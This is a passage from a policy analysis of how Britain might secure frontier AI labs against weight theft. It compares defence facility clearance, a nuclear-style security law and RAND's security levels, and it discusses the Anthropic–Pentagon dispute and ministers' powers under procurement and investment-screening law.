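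Supporters answer that companies can separate secret work without stopping it. Defence contractors already set aside part of a building for classified projects, and some trading firms keep their strategies secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. AI labs have begun to do the same. OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and Meta keeps its leading AI team in a building that even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter, according to Constantin, who cites the Financial Times.

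These examples show that a lab can divide up its work and still compete. They are less informative about clearance, because OpenAI and Meta still choose who to hire and when each person starts. Under the British system, a lab would have to wait for officials to decide and might never learn why they rejected someone. In Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026), Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says some labs may not want the kind of governance that traditional defence companies accept.

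## The view that AI labs need a security law of their own

Parliament could instead pass a security law written for AI. It would cover any company that holds a sufficiently dangerous model in Britain, whether or not the company works for the government. Its controls would be designed for the computers that train and run models. Mahmood wants minimum standards for every American developer for similar reasons. Nobody seems to have drafted a complete law of this kind for Britain, but the rules for civil nuclear power are a close precedent.

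### Why tie the duty to the model

FSC depends on whether a lab holds classified material, not on how dangerous its models are. If two labs train equally capable models and only one sells to the MOD, a thief would gain as much from stealing either model, but the government can use a contract to demand security from only one lab. That lab could avoid the requirements by giving up the work. A law based on a model's capabilities would apply the same requirements to both labs.

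The law could also avoid rules that suit secret documents better than AI models. It could allow the computers that hold the weights to receive questions from the public but limit how much data may leave them, whereas the SECRET rules would isolate those computers.

### How civil nuclear security works

Like AI labs, civil nuclear companies hold property that could do great harm in the wrong hands, but they do not hold it for the MOD. EDF, for example, runs Britain's nuclear power stations to sell electricity. *The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003* therefore require an approved security plan for every civil nuclear site, whoever its customers are. The regulations exempt sites that operate wholly or mainly for the MOD, but a single MOD contract does not exempt a company.

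The Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR's) guide for its inspectors, *Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003* (2022), explains why the government made these rules. In the late 1990s officials recognised that the earlier rules were too weak and that the security regulator was effectively part of an organisation it regulated. The government set up an independent regulator in 2001, and ONR now has that role.

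The company writes the plan, which must describe how it will protect the site, the nuclear material, the related equipment and software, and any sensitive information. The plan must also state how many guards and police officers will be present and how staff will practise for emergencies. ONR checks the plan against its published security principles and either approves it or requires changes. ONR can approve a plan with known gaps if the company records what it will fix and by when.

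Once ONR has approved the plan, the company must follow it. Important changes need fresh approval, but the company may make minor changes without asking if ONR has agreed in advance that changes of that kind are unlikely to harm security. For building work that might affect security, ONR expects a temporary plan at least 28 days before the work starts.

The company must also ensure that its staff have passed the right checks, including contractors and subcontractors with access to the site, the material or the sensitive information. The company carries out the BPSS check itself. People may also need a higher level of vetting (a Counter Terrorist Check, Security Check or Developed Vetting), for which ONR is the authority across the industry. ONR sets the level for each role in a document marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, so the public cannot see which level a role requires.

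ONR's inspectors can examine any part of a company's security at any time. The company must report incidents within 24 hours, including attempted thefts, suspected leaks and most failures to follow the plan. If it cannot write a report in that time, it must phone one in and confirm it in writing within 48 hours. ONR tells its inspectors to remind companies that an ongoing investigation is no reason to delay a report.

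Breaking the rules is a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine or both. A court fined Sellafield, the state-owned company that runs Britain's largest nuclear waste site, £332,500 for failing to follow its own approved cyber security plan, according to usecure's *Cybersecurity Compliance Standards for the UK Nuclear Energy Sector*. A company can commit this offence even if nobody attacks it. ONR can also order a company to take particular steps. The company cannot appeal to a tribunal, but it can ask the High Court to review whether the order is lawful.

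The industry pays for most of this. ONR charges companies for its work, and the companies pay for their own security, including the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, the armed police force that guards the most sensitive sites.

### The same duties in an AI lab

The table shows how Parliament might adapt the nuclear rules.

| Duty | Civil nuclear company | AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The company runs a nuclear site or holds more than a set amount of nuclear material | The lab holds the weights of a model that reaches a set level of dangerous ability |
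| Threat to prepare for | An official description of likely attackers | The same, with more weight on hackers and foreign intelligence services |
| Security plan | One for each site | One for each office or data centre that can reach the weights |
| Vetting | BPSS, CTC, SC or DV | The same levels, with the deepest checks for people who can copy weights or tamper with training |
| Changes | Approval for important changes, advance permission for minor ones | Advance permission for most software updates |
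| Incidents | Report within 24 hours | The same, including any suspected copying of weights |
| Failure to comply | Prosecution | Prosecution |
| Cost | Mostly paid by the industry | Mostly paid by the labs |

Vetting might be the most useful part to copy. A lab can have its staff vetted only if a government department is responsible for their roles. If an AI regulator acted as a vetting authority, as ONR does, it could have people vetted because of what they could do with the weights, even if their employer had no government contract.

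The nuclear comparison is weakest on theft. Inspectors can weigh plutonium to check whether any is missing, and the strictest category starts at two kilograms, well below the amount needed for a bomb. Copying a lab's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so counting files would not reveal the theft. Police might recover stolen plutonium, but they could never be sure of finding every copy of a model. An AI law would therefore have to concentrate on preventing copying and recording every attempt.

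Nuclear law already covers some things that thieves can copy. Companies that hold sensitive nuclear information or uranium enrichment software in Britain must keep the risk of theft, loss or disclosure to a minimum, even if the enrichment happens in another country. The Office for Nuclear Regulation sorts these companies into four risk groups and demands more evidence from those whose holdings pose more risk. Because AI weights can also be copied, these rules are probably a better model for them than the rules for plutonium.

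They exempt information that someone has already lawfully made public. A similar exemption for AI would sensibly leave out models that anyone can download, but it would let a lab escape its duties by publishing its weights, unless Parliament restricted publication as well.

The danger of a model also changes faster than that of nuclear material. Plutonium stays dangerous for many thousands of years, but according to AISI's figures, open models match a closed model's cyber skills within months. The regulator would have to keep revising its threshold and releasing older models from the rules. It would also have to set the threshold without a measure as clear as two kilograms of plutonium.

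### Security levels for model weights

The best-known attempt to design controls for AI labs is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024). It draws on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels. Each level is meant to stop more capable attackers than the one below and includes all the lower levels' controls.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
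|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, records of who accessed the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Tight limits on access, software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
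| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except for serving customers, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

RAND's security levels could help a regulator decide what a security plan must achieve, but RAND says they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. In 2024, it judged that no lab could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

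The limit on outgoing data is an example of a control that suits AI in particular, because leading models take up terabytes of storage while the text they produce takes up very little. If the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabit a second, the computer could still send about 40 pages of plain text every second, but a thief would need about six months to copy two terabytes of model weights.

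The limit protects much less when a lab serves the public. If a million customers each received ten words a second, the lab would need to send about 480 megabits a second. A thief who could use all that capacity could copy the weights in a little over nine hours. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The limits probably work best for models that a lab uses only internally.

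A non-profit group of engineers and security specialists has since turned the top level into a draft standard. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attacker with 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

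The draft puts research and training on a network with no outside connections. The weights sit in smaller "enclaves" within that network, each in a single building, where only tested and approved code may run. Staff must move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks, which could make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. The draft also sets five levels of staff vetting and bars anyone from working alone in the most sensitive areas.

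Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough to counter this threat, and suggest that labs may need classified contracts or a new law to get government help. Britain's nuclear regime is one precedent, since it gives civilian companies access to government vetting without a defence contract.

RAND's researchers have also extended the levels to training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal a method, some as simple as overhearing a short conversation or seeing a screen. Its main remedy is to divide knowledge so that few people know a whole method. Stopping the most capable states could also mean restricting travel and remote work. A law that covered only weights would therefore miss some of a lab's most valuable secrets, but extending it to methods would cause much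 of the damage to research that critics expect from defence-style security.

### The British research programme

In January 2026 the government announced a programme to develop better protection for AI computing. DSIT, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre run it together. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) invited AI developers, data-centre operators, chip makers and researchers to send their views by 28 February, and listed eight possible areas of research:

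1. separating AI systems that need different levels of trust, and controlling what passes between them;
2. proving that the hardware, software and weights in use are the approved versions;
3. preventing unauthorised copying of weights, much as film companies try to prevent copying of films;
4. confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a computer is working on it;
5. cryptography that reduces how much of the data or model a computer has to expose;
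6. watching the fast connections between AI chips and storage for signs of theft;
7. collecting records from the whole system so that staff can spot and investigate intrusions;
8. stopping attackers from reconstructing a model or its data from its answers.

The last of these would help against distillation. None of the eight deals with vetting staff or guarding buildings, so a security law would have to take those rules from elsewhere, such as the nuclear regime.

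The government said it would use the replies to set research priorities and plan technical trials, and that it might publish a short summary. techUK's *Member roundtable* records that the technology trade body met its members to discuss the call. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group, sent a response the day before the deadline. By May the UK government had added nothing to the call's web page, and no summary or trial results seem to have appeared since. The programme has therefore produced a list of research problems for a future regulator, but no standard it could enforce yet.

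### The government's position on AI legislation

Britain has no general law on frontier AI, and as of late 2026 the government does not want one. In June, according to Westminster Brief, peers were still asking ministers for the "promised AI Bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that by October the government was struggling to agree how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address.

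That month Kanishka Narayan, by then Minister for Artificial Intelligence with a seat in cabinet, sounded more open to new laws. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Narayan also wanted AISI to have a significant role in shaping technical standards.

A week later the government proposed an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which brings data centres under cyber security regulation. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand AI cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would consult industry and set the details later through secondary legislation.

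*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical article, argues that the amendment would reach much further, letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish companies that refuse. If an energy company used a lab's model, for example, the lab could count as one of its critical suppliers. The amendment could therefore lead to security rules for labs, but how well it protected model weights would depend on regulations that ministers had not yet written.

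In November a committee of MPs asked for much more. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British AI safety rules, including the lack of any legal power to gain access to models, require incident reports or stop a release. The committee also wants controls on how labs train and contain models before release. None of the ten gaps specifically covers weight theft or staff vetting, so ministers who accepted the whole list would still have to design the security rules.

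On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, rejected a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI, and opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that Reynolds feared Britain could lose access to the best models. Officials also worry that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. The same fears would apply to a law against theft, though Reynolds was not discussing one.

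### The lack of a settled standard

Critics can fairly object that nobody yet knows what such a law should require. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed modestly on SL3, but they disagreed deeply about the two highest levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a lab must cut the number of people with access to its weights to a few dozen or fewer. If Parliament wrote the wrong controls into law, labs might spend heavily on them and neglect better ones.

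The nuclear regime offers a partial answer, because the law requires an approved plan and leaves most of the controls to the company and the regulator. The rules were prescriptive at first, partly because companies and the regulator lacked experience. Since 2017, without a new law, ONR has judged companies more by what their security achieves. An AI regulator could likewise begin with the controls experts agree on and set dates for harder ones.

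This would allow a cautious start, but perhaps not a very useful one. RAND found that many organisations already had many of the lower-level controls. Experts disagree about the rules that would make the most difference against foreign intelligence services. To judge a lab's plan for meeting those rules, the regulator would need specialists who understand both AI computing and state hackers, and the labs want to hire the same people.

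### Labs that stay away

Other critics fear that labs would avoid Britain. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports Reynolds's point that the United States and China dominate frontier AI development, which limits what a British law can do. Unlike a power station, a lab can avoid a British inspection by keeping its weights in an American data centre and serving British customers over the internet.

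Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, according to Constantin. A security law could use this power to require any lab that sells in Britain to protect its weights everywhere, including abroad. But this would make Reynolds's fear more realistic, because a lab might give up its British customers rather than let British inspectors into its data centres in California. Britain could reduce that risk by accepting inspections by a trusted American body, if one existed.

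Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation, but Britain had no frontier AI law to cause its 7%, and the EU, which does have an AI law, was only four percentage points higher. The figures suggest that rules may delay some releases, but they don't show that a security law would drive labs away.

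An international agreement would make it harder for labs to avoid the rules by choosing another country. Nuclear security has such an agreement, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which was adopted in 1979 and now has more than 140 member states, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation. It took more than seven years to come into force, which is a long time in AI development. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is collecting evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, when it leads the G20.

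## The view that labs should be kept out of the clearance system

Some critics want general-purpose AI companies kept out of the security state entirely. They argue that clearance would hide labs from the public, give the government power over them, favour labs that already have clearance, and subject staff to intrusive checks.

Nobody in Britain seems to have campaigned specifically against clearing AI labs. The case against it comes mostly from critics of a wider trend that RUSI calls securitisation, in which officials treat an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group may settle it outside ordinary politics. American industry bodies and civil liberties groups have made related arguments in court.

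### Secrecy and public scrutiny

The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025 and formed a partnership with Dstl, the MOD's research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed signs that AISI might study the risks of military AI. But she warned that "superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could get systems approved before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation that was insulated from industry partnerships.

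Khlaaf did not mention clearance, but her warning applies to it. FSC tests whether a site can guard secrets, not whether a model works safely. A busy department might still take clearance as a sign that it can trust a lab in general. Outside researchers could not easily correct the mistake, because they could not see classified test results and the lab could not say that it was cleared.

Governments can inspect AI models without this much secrecy. RUSI contrasts the American executive order of June 2026 with the EU's AI Act. The order uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government should preview, while the Act gives officials published powers to demand documents and evaluate models.

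Supporters of clearance can reply that the secrecy covers only government work, and that labs already keep their training methods secret. They can add that theft also puts a model beyond public control, because a foreign intelligence service could remove the safeguards from its copy, and no British court, regulator or newspaper could find out how the service used it.

This is a good reason to protect the weights, but not to hide from the public whether a lab has passed an inspection. The MOD's fear of drawing attention to a cleared site makes sense for an obscure engineering firm, but much less sense for a famous AI lab that hostile states already know about.

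### Whistleblowing by cleared staff

Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, employers may not punish workers for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as crimes or dangers to health and safety. Workers can report to their employer or an official regulator and, under stricter conditions, to a journalist. They lose this protection if making the report is a crime.

If a lab became a government contractor, its employees would commit an offence under the Official Secrets Act 1989 by making a damaging disclosure of defence information without lawful authority. The Act has no public interest defence. Ministers can also formally notify people who work closely with the intelligence agencies that a stricter rule applies to them, under which a disclosure can be an offence even if it does no damage.

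Suppose a lab's model searches the MOD's SECRET warship records, and a cleared engineer finds that it misses some reports of pump faults. Her managers tell her to keep quiet. She still has several options:

- She can go over their heads to the company's security controller or the director responsible for security.
- She can normally tell the MOD project team, which needs the information to manage the contract.
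- She can ask for official permission to give the classified details to a lawyer or anyone else outside.
- If the commercial model has the same flaw, she can report that under the ordinary rules, provided she reveals nothing about the ships.

These channels may fail if the lab and the MOD both want to avoid embarrassment. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended a public interest defence and an independent commissioner to investigate concerns that people could not lawfully make public. Parliament included neither in the National Security Act 2023.

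Defenders of the present law answer that one employee cannot judge how much damage a leak would do, and that officials who know the whole project can fix the fault without revealing it to an enemy. They can also point out that if only a lab's government work were secret, few of its staff would be affected. The objection is much stronger against proposals to make a lab's own models state secrets, because staff might then risk prosecution for warning the public about a product that millions of people use.

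### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Critics also fear that a government could use its position as a lab's customer to control what the lab does. The main evidence is a dispute in the United States over Anthropic's model Claude.

The facts up to March 2026 come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's security agency had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these bans only through the contract, because it could not see how the military used the model.

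In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses", because it did not want any supplier to have a veto over military decisions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Other model makers accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

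On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

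Formal designations under two laws followed in early March. The day after Hegseth signed them, a senior Pentagon official was still emailing Anthropic about contract wording, writing that "we are very close here". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic gave evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The Clearinghouse also lists briefs supporting Anthropic from retired military officers, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

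### Two courts disagree

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in separate courts. The table compares the California order with the appeal ruling, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| | California court, 27 August 2026 | Washington appeal court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on sensitive military computer systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
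| The risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon thought essential |
| Procedure | Unfair, because Anthropic had no hearing first | Fair, because Anthropic could respond afterwards |
| Result | Designation set aside and wider bans found illegal | Designation upheld by two judges to one |

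Much of the argument was about whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a war. The Pentagon had said that Anthropic could disable or alter the model, but in the California case nobody disputed that the company could not reach a copy once the Pentagon had installed it. The appeal judges reasoned that the military would need new versions, and that Anthropic would decide through training how each one behaved. A lab may therefore be unable to switch off a model it has delivered but still control how later versions behave.

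The appeal judges did not think Anthropic had bad motives, but they held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor openly enforcing its own terms, and warned that the next supplier would also have to accept the government's demands or risk being named a threat.

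The CCIA, an American technology trade body, also objects to the ruling. It argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply-chain risk. On the other side, Thayer accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the Pentagon or decline its business, but says the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

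On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeal court to rehear the case. By September the Pentagon had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have decided yet.

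### What the dispute means for Britain

The dispute shows that a government can make a lab lose far more money for refusing a contract term than the contract was worth. Hegseth used procurement law and the Pentagon's influence over its other suppliers, so the dispute does not show that clearance gave the government this power. Anthropic's clearance did not protect it, but a lab with no clearance could have faced the same designation if defence contractors used its model. To avoid such pressure, a lab would have to limit how much it depended on defence customers, whether or not they required clearance.

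Anthropic's clearance also did not stop its chief executive, Dario Amodei, from publishing a long essay and giving a newspaper interview about military AI. The California court found that the government then punished Anthropic for such criticism, and that punishment may discourage other cleared companies from speaking out.

Constantin argues that the dispute could not take the same form in Europe, where a lab that refused a military use would rely on its contract and have no designation to challenge. This is less true of Britain, where the Procurement Act 2023 lets ministers put a supplier on a debarment list if they consider it a threat to national security. Ministers do not appear to have used this power against an AI lab, and it is unclear whether refusing a contract term could count as such a threat.

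A British lab might also find it harder to prove that ministers had treated it unfairly. Anthropic obtained the Pentagon's internal memo, and the court published extracts. If ISAC refused to grant a lab FSC, it could withhold its reasons. The lab could ask a court to review the decision, but ministers could apply to present secret evidence in the lab's absence.

The pressure on a lab would depend on its other income. A lab that earns £2 billion a year, including £40 million from classified work, would lose 2% of its revenue if it lost that work. The same loss would be 80% of revenue for a defence start-up that earns £50 million. Most frontier labs are closer to the first case, but they would lose more if, as in America, other defence suppliers also had to stop using the lab's model.

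RUSI suggests a common standard for government access as a partial remedy. Without one, each lab negotiates alone and is easier to pressure. Published rules would give labs firmer grounds for resisting demands that went beyond them, though they would not remove the pressure. This is also an argument for a security law that applies to every lab.

The reply to the leverage argument is that elected governments should have leverage over companies whose products they use in war. Few people would defend a shipbuilder that tried to decide which lawful missions its ships could sail on. But a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else. The Pentagon could have done this without trying to cut Anthropic off from its other customers.

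### An advantage over newcomers

Clearance has fixed costs, which are harder for small companies to bear. If a secure room and an isolated network cost £1 million, that is 20% of a year's revenue for a start-up earning £5 million, but 0.02% for a lab earning £5 billion. RUSI makes a similar point about early access to models in the United States, where becoming a trusted partner of the government can help a lab win contracts and keep competitors out.

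The MOD's rule against favouring cleared bidders limits this advantage, and a start-up can avoid most of the costs by installing its model on the government's own network. But a project team in a hurry still has reason to hope a cleared company wins, because the team would not have to wait for ISAC to clear the winner.

The government could also suffer if only two or three labs had cleared sites and experienced staff, because departments would find it hard to replace a lab that raised its prices or refused to allow a particular use. The Pentagon was able to drop Anthropic partly because other labs were willing to take over the work.

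### Private life and unequal treatment

Developed Vetting is intrusive by design. An official asks an engineer about her health, sexual history, debts and beliefs, and UKSV may also check her partner, who has not applied for the job. If she refuses vetting, she may lose the role. UKSV normally keeps her data for 15 years after the clearance ends. The theft of 22 million clearance files from the US government shows that such records can help foreign spies find people to blackmail.

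Vetting may also be harder on some groups. A British engineer who grew up abroad, or whose parents live there, may have fewer British records for UKSV to check and more foreign connections to explain. The Equality Act 2010 allows treatment that would otherwise be unlawful discrimination if it is a proportionate way to protect national security.

There seem to be no public figures on British vetting refusals by ethnicity or national origin, so nobody outside government can tell whether outcomes are unequal. A single lab would have too few applicants to find out. Suppose UKSV refused 2% of applicants from one group and 4% from another. A lab that put forward 100 people from each group would expect two refusals in the first and four in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. UKSV handles enough cases to test for a pattern, but its refusal rates would miss people who withdrew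 during a long delay or never applied because they expected to fail.

Supporters of vetting reply that the questions are intrusive because they cover the weaknesses hostile states look for, and that most people at a lab would never need Developed Vetting. They can also argue that staff would face checks even without state involvement, because labs have their own reasons to vet people. An engineer who fails a company's checks may have no right of appeal comparable to the one in government vetting.

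## Whether existing law lets ministers clear a lab that holds no government secrets

No existing law lets ministers simply order a frontier lab to have its site cleared and its staff vetted. Ministers can set security conditions when they buy from a lab or when someone invests in one, and the courts can punish people who steal a lab's secrets for a foreign state. To see how far each power goes, suppose a company registered in London has trained a leading model with private money. It employs 3,000 people, has not released the model's weights and has never worked for the government.

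### Why the lab does not qualify for clearance

The London lab has no sponsor and holds no government secrets, so it fails two of the MOD's tests for Facility Security Clearance (FSC). Its own model weights don't count as government secrets, however dangerous they are, because *PPN 012* applies the classification policy only to work that suppliers do under government contracts.

Neither test comes from an Act of Parliament. The Ministry of Defence wrote the eligibility rules as a supplement to a Cabinet Office security standard, so ministers could rewrite them without asking Parliament. They could, for example, let a department sponsor any lab whose models reached a certain level of ability. Inspectors could then review the site and UKSV could vet the staff, if the lab and its employees agreed.

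A change of policy would not let officials inspect a lab that refused them entry. They need legal authority to enter private premises against the owner's wishes, as the courts established in *Entick v Carrington* (1765) after the king's messengers searched a writer's house. Ministers could therefore run a voluntary scheme with only a change of policy and enough inspectors, but they would need a power granted by Parliament to make it compulsory.

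### Security as a condition of a contract

A department that wants to buy the lab's model can ask for more than FSC normally requires, within limits set by the Procurement Act 2023. A condition for entering a competition must be a proportionate way to check that the supplier can perform the contract, and the criteria for choosing the winner must relate to what the department is buying.

The previous rules for defence purchases set a firmer limit on the security terms a buyer could demand. The UK government's *DSPCR Chapter 12* says these terms could not exceed what a supplier needed to do to get clearance for the tier of information in the contract. For example, a buyer with SECRET records could not have insisted on TOP SECRET controls. Those rules do not apply to purchases begun since 24 February 2025, and the 2023 Act does not appear to contain such a specific limit. Buyers may now have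 a little more freedom, but they must still justify what they ask for.

Suppose the MOD offers £2 million for a model to search SECRET maintenance records on its own network. The MOD could reasonably require vetting for the engineers who prepare and install the model, and proof that the delivered file matches the one it tested. It could probably also require the lab to report any theft of the original weights, since an enemy could use a stolen copy to find ways to fool the MOD's system.

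A condition that required vetting all 3,000 employees and isolating every data centre would be much harder to justify. The danger from a stolen copy is a reason to protect the version that the MOD uses, but not the payroll office or next year's model. A rival bidder that could not meet such a condition could ask a court to rule it disproportionate.

The MOD might avoid that challenge, because the Act lets a buyer exempt a contract altogether in the interests of national security. The Act also has separate provisions for defence and security contracts. UK government guidance lists examples of these, including contracts for military or sensitive equipment and for goods or services with wholly military purposes. A model for planning air strikes would fit those examples better than a chatbot for civil servants.

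The lab can decline to bid, however demanding the terms are. If the government bought the model through a cloud company instead, the lab would have no direct contract with the government. The department could require the cloud company to pass on the security terms, but the lab could refuse them. But a lab that does accept the terms can promise to protect its weights anywhere in the world, including in data centres that British inspectors have no right to enter.

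### Whether weights can become classified

Some weights can be classified. If engineers trained a copy of the lab's model on SECRET records under a contract, as in the earlier warship example, the MOD could classify that copy.

How far the classification spreads may depend on how the engineers save their changes to the model. They can store them in a separate, much smaller file, called an adapter, which the computer combines with the ordinary weights when the model runs. The adapter could then be SECRET while the ordinary weights stayed commercial. If the engineers merged the two into one file, the MOD would probably have to treat the whole file as SECRET.

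The lab's original model would normally stay unclassified, but its next public model could become classified by accident if an engineer copied some of the SECRET records into the training data. Anyone who could extract those records from the model's weights would then have government secrets. The lab would have broken its contract, and the MOD could reasonably demand that it isolate or destroy the model. But ministers could not bring an unwilling lab into the system this way, because the lab must first agree to receive the records.

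The government has no general power to classify a model because it is dangerous. Britain has no AI equivalent of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment of its creation, even if a private person creates it.

Marking the lab's weights SECRET would not make it a crime to disclose them. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, whether a disclosure is a crime depends on what the information is about, how the person came to have it and, for most offences, whether the disclosure does damage. The nearest thing to a power over private technology is the MOD's "private venture" condition on defence suppliers' self-funded work, but it also comes from a contract, so it does not bind the London lab.

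### Conditions on an investment or takeover

Ministers' power over a private lab is strongest when someone buys into it. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lets them examine a deal that gives someone control of a company or an asset, if they reasonably suspect a risk to national security. An investor gains control when its shares or votes rise above 25% or 50%, or reach 75%. A smaller stake also counts if it lets the investor materially influence the company's policy.

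The Act's examples of assets include trade secrets, source code, algorithms and software. Weights would almost certainly qualify if the lab used them for its work in Britain or to serve British customers. A buyer gains control of an asset by acquiring a right to use it or to direct its use. The London lab could therefore come within the Act by licensing its weights to a cloud company, even if it sold no shares.

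Buyers must get approval in advance for certain deals in 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI, and a deal that goes ahead without approval is void. *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), the regulations that define these areas, currently cover AI research and development for only three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; and cyber security. A lab that trains its models to find software flaws would probably fall under cyber security.

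The government plans to widen the definition for developers and narrow it for users. Its 2026 consultation response, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*, proposes to focus on companies that create or modify AI systems and leave out most that only use them. Some respondents wanted a threshold based on computing power. In late September, RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* said the government's changes to the sensitive areas still needed secondary legislation.

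Critical suppliers to government are another of the 17 areas. A company counts as one if a government contract involves processing or storing SECRET or TOP SECRET material, requires List X status, or requires employees to have at least a Security Check. If the London lab sent vetted engineers to work in a government building, a future buyer might have to notify the government even though the lab's own site had no clearance. The government plans to replace "List X" with FSC in this definition and add a reference to IPSA. The 17 areas determine only who has to notify, and ministers can examine a risky deal in any part of the economy.

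**What ministers can order.** If ministers find a risk, they can make a final order that blocks the deal, undoes it or sets conditions. Section 26 of the Act lets them require people "to do, or not to do, particular things" and appoint someone to supervise a company's activities. An order can also cover what a company does abroad if it carries on business in the UK, so an American lab with a London office could receive an order about its data centres in California.

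Ministers have already used final orders to require vetting. The order closest to FSC appears in the UK government's *Acquisition of Ultra PMES Limited by ESCO Maritime Solutions Limited* (2025), which concerns a supplier to British defence programmes. Ministers required a director and a chief security officer appointed under the government's terms, a committee on national security, and security clearance for board members. The company also had to do certain defence work only in the UK.

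Agile Analog, a chip-technology company, is a better comparison for the London lab. In the UK government's *Acquisition of an additional 48.9% shareholding in Agile Analog Limited* (2025), ministers required UKSV clearance for some of the directors and notice before the company transferred its technology to its investor. Their stated reason was the company's role as a supplier to the microelectronics industry, and the published notice does not mention classified information. This suggests ministers can require vetting because of the technology a company holds, even if it holds no government secrets.

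Other orders deal with data, cyber security and where a company works:

- The UK government's *Acquisition of Investigo Limited by Career International AP (Hong Kong) Limited* (2025) imposes a "comprehensive package" of security rules to protect personal data.
- The UK government's *Acquisition of Manx Telecom Trading Limited by Dunlop Bidco Limited* (2026) requires a cyber security group inside the company and a senior executive to oversee it.
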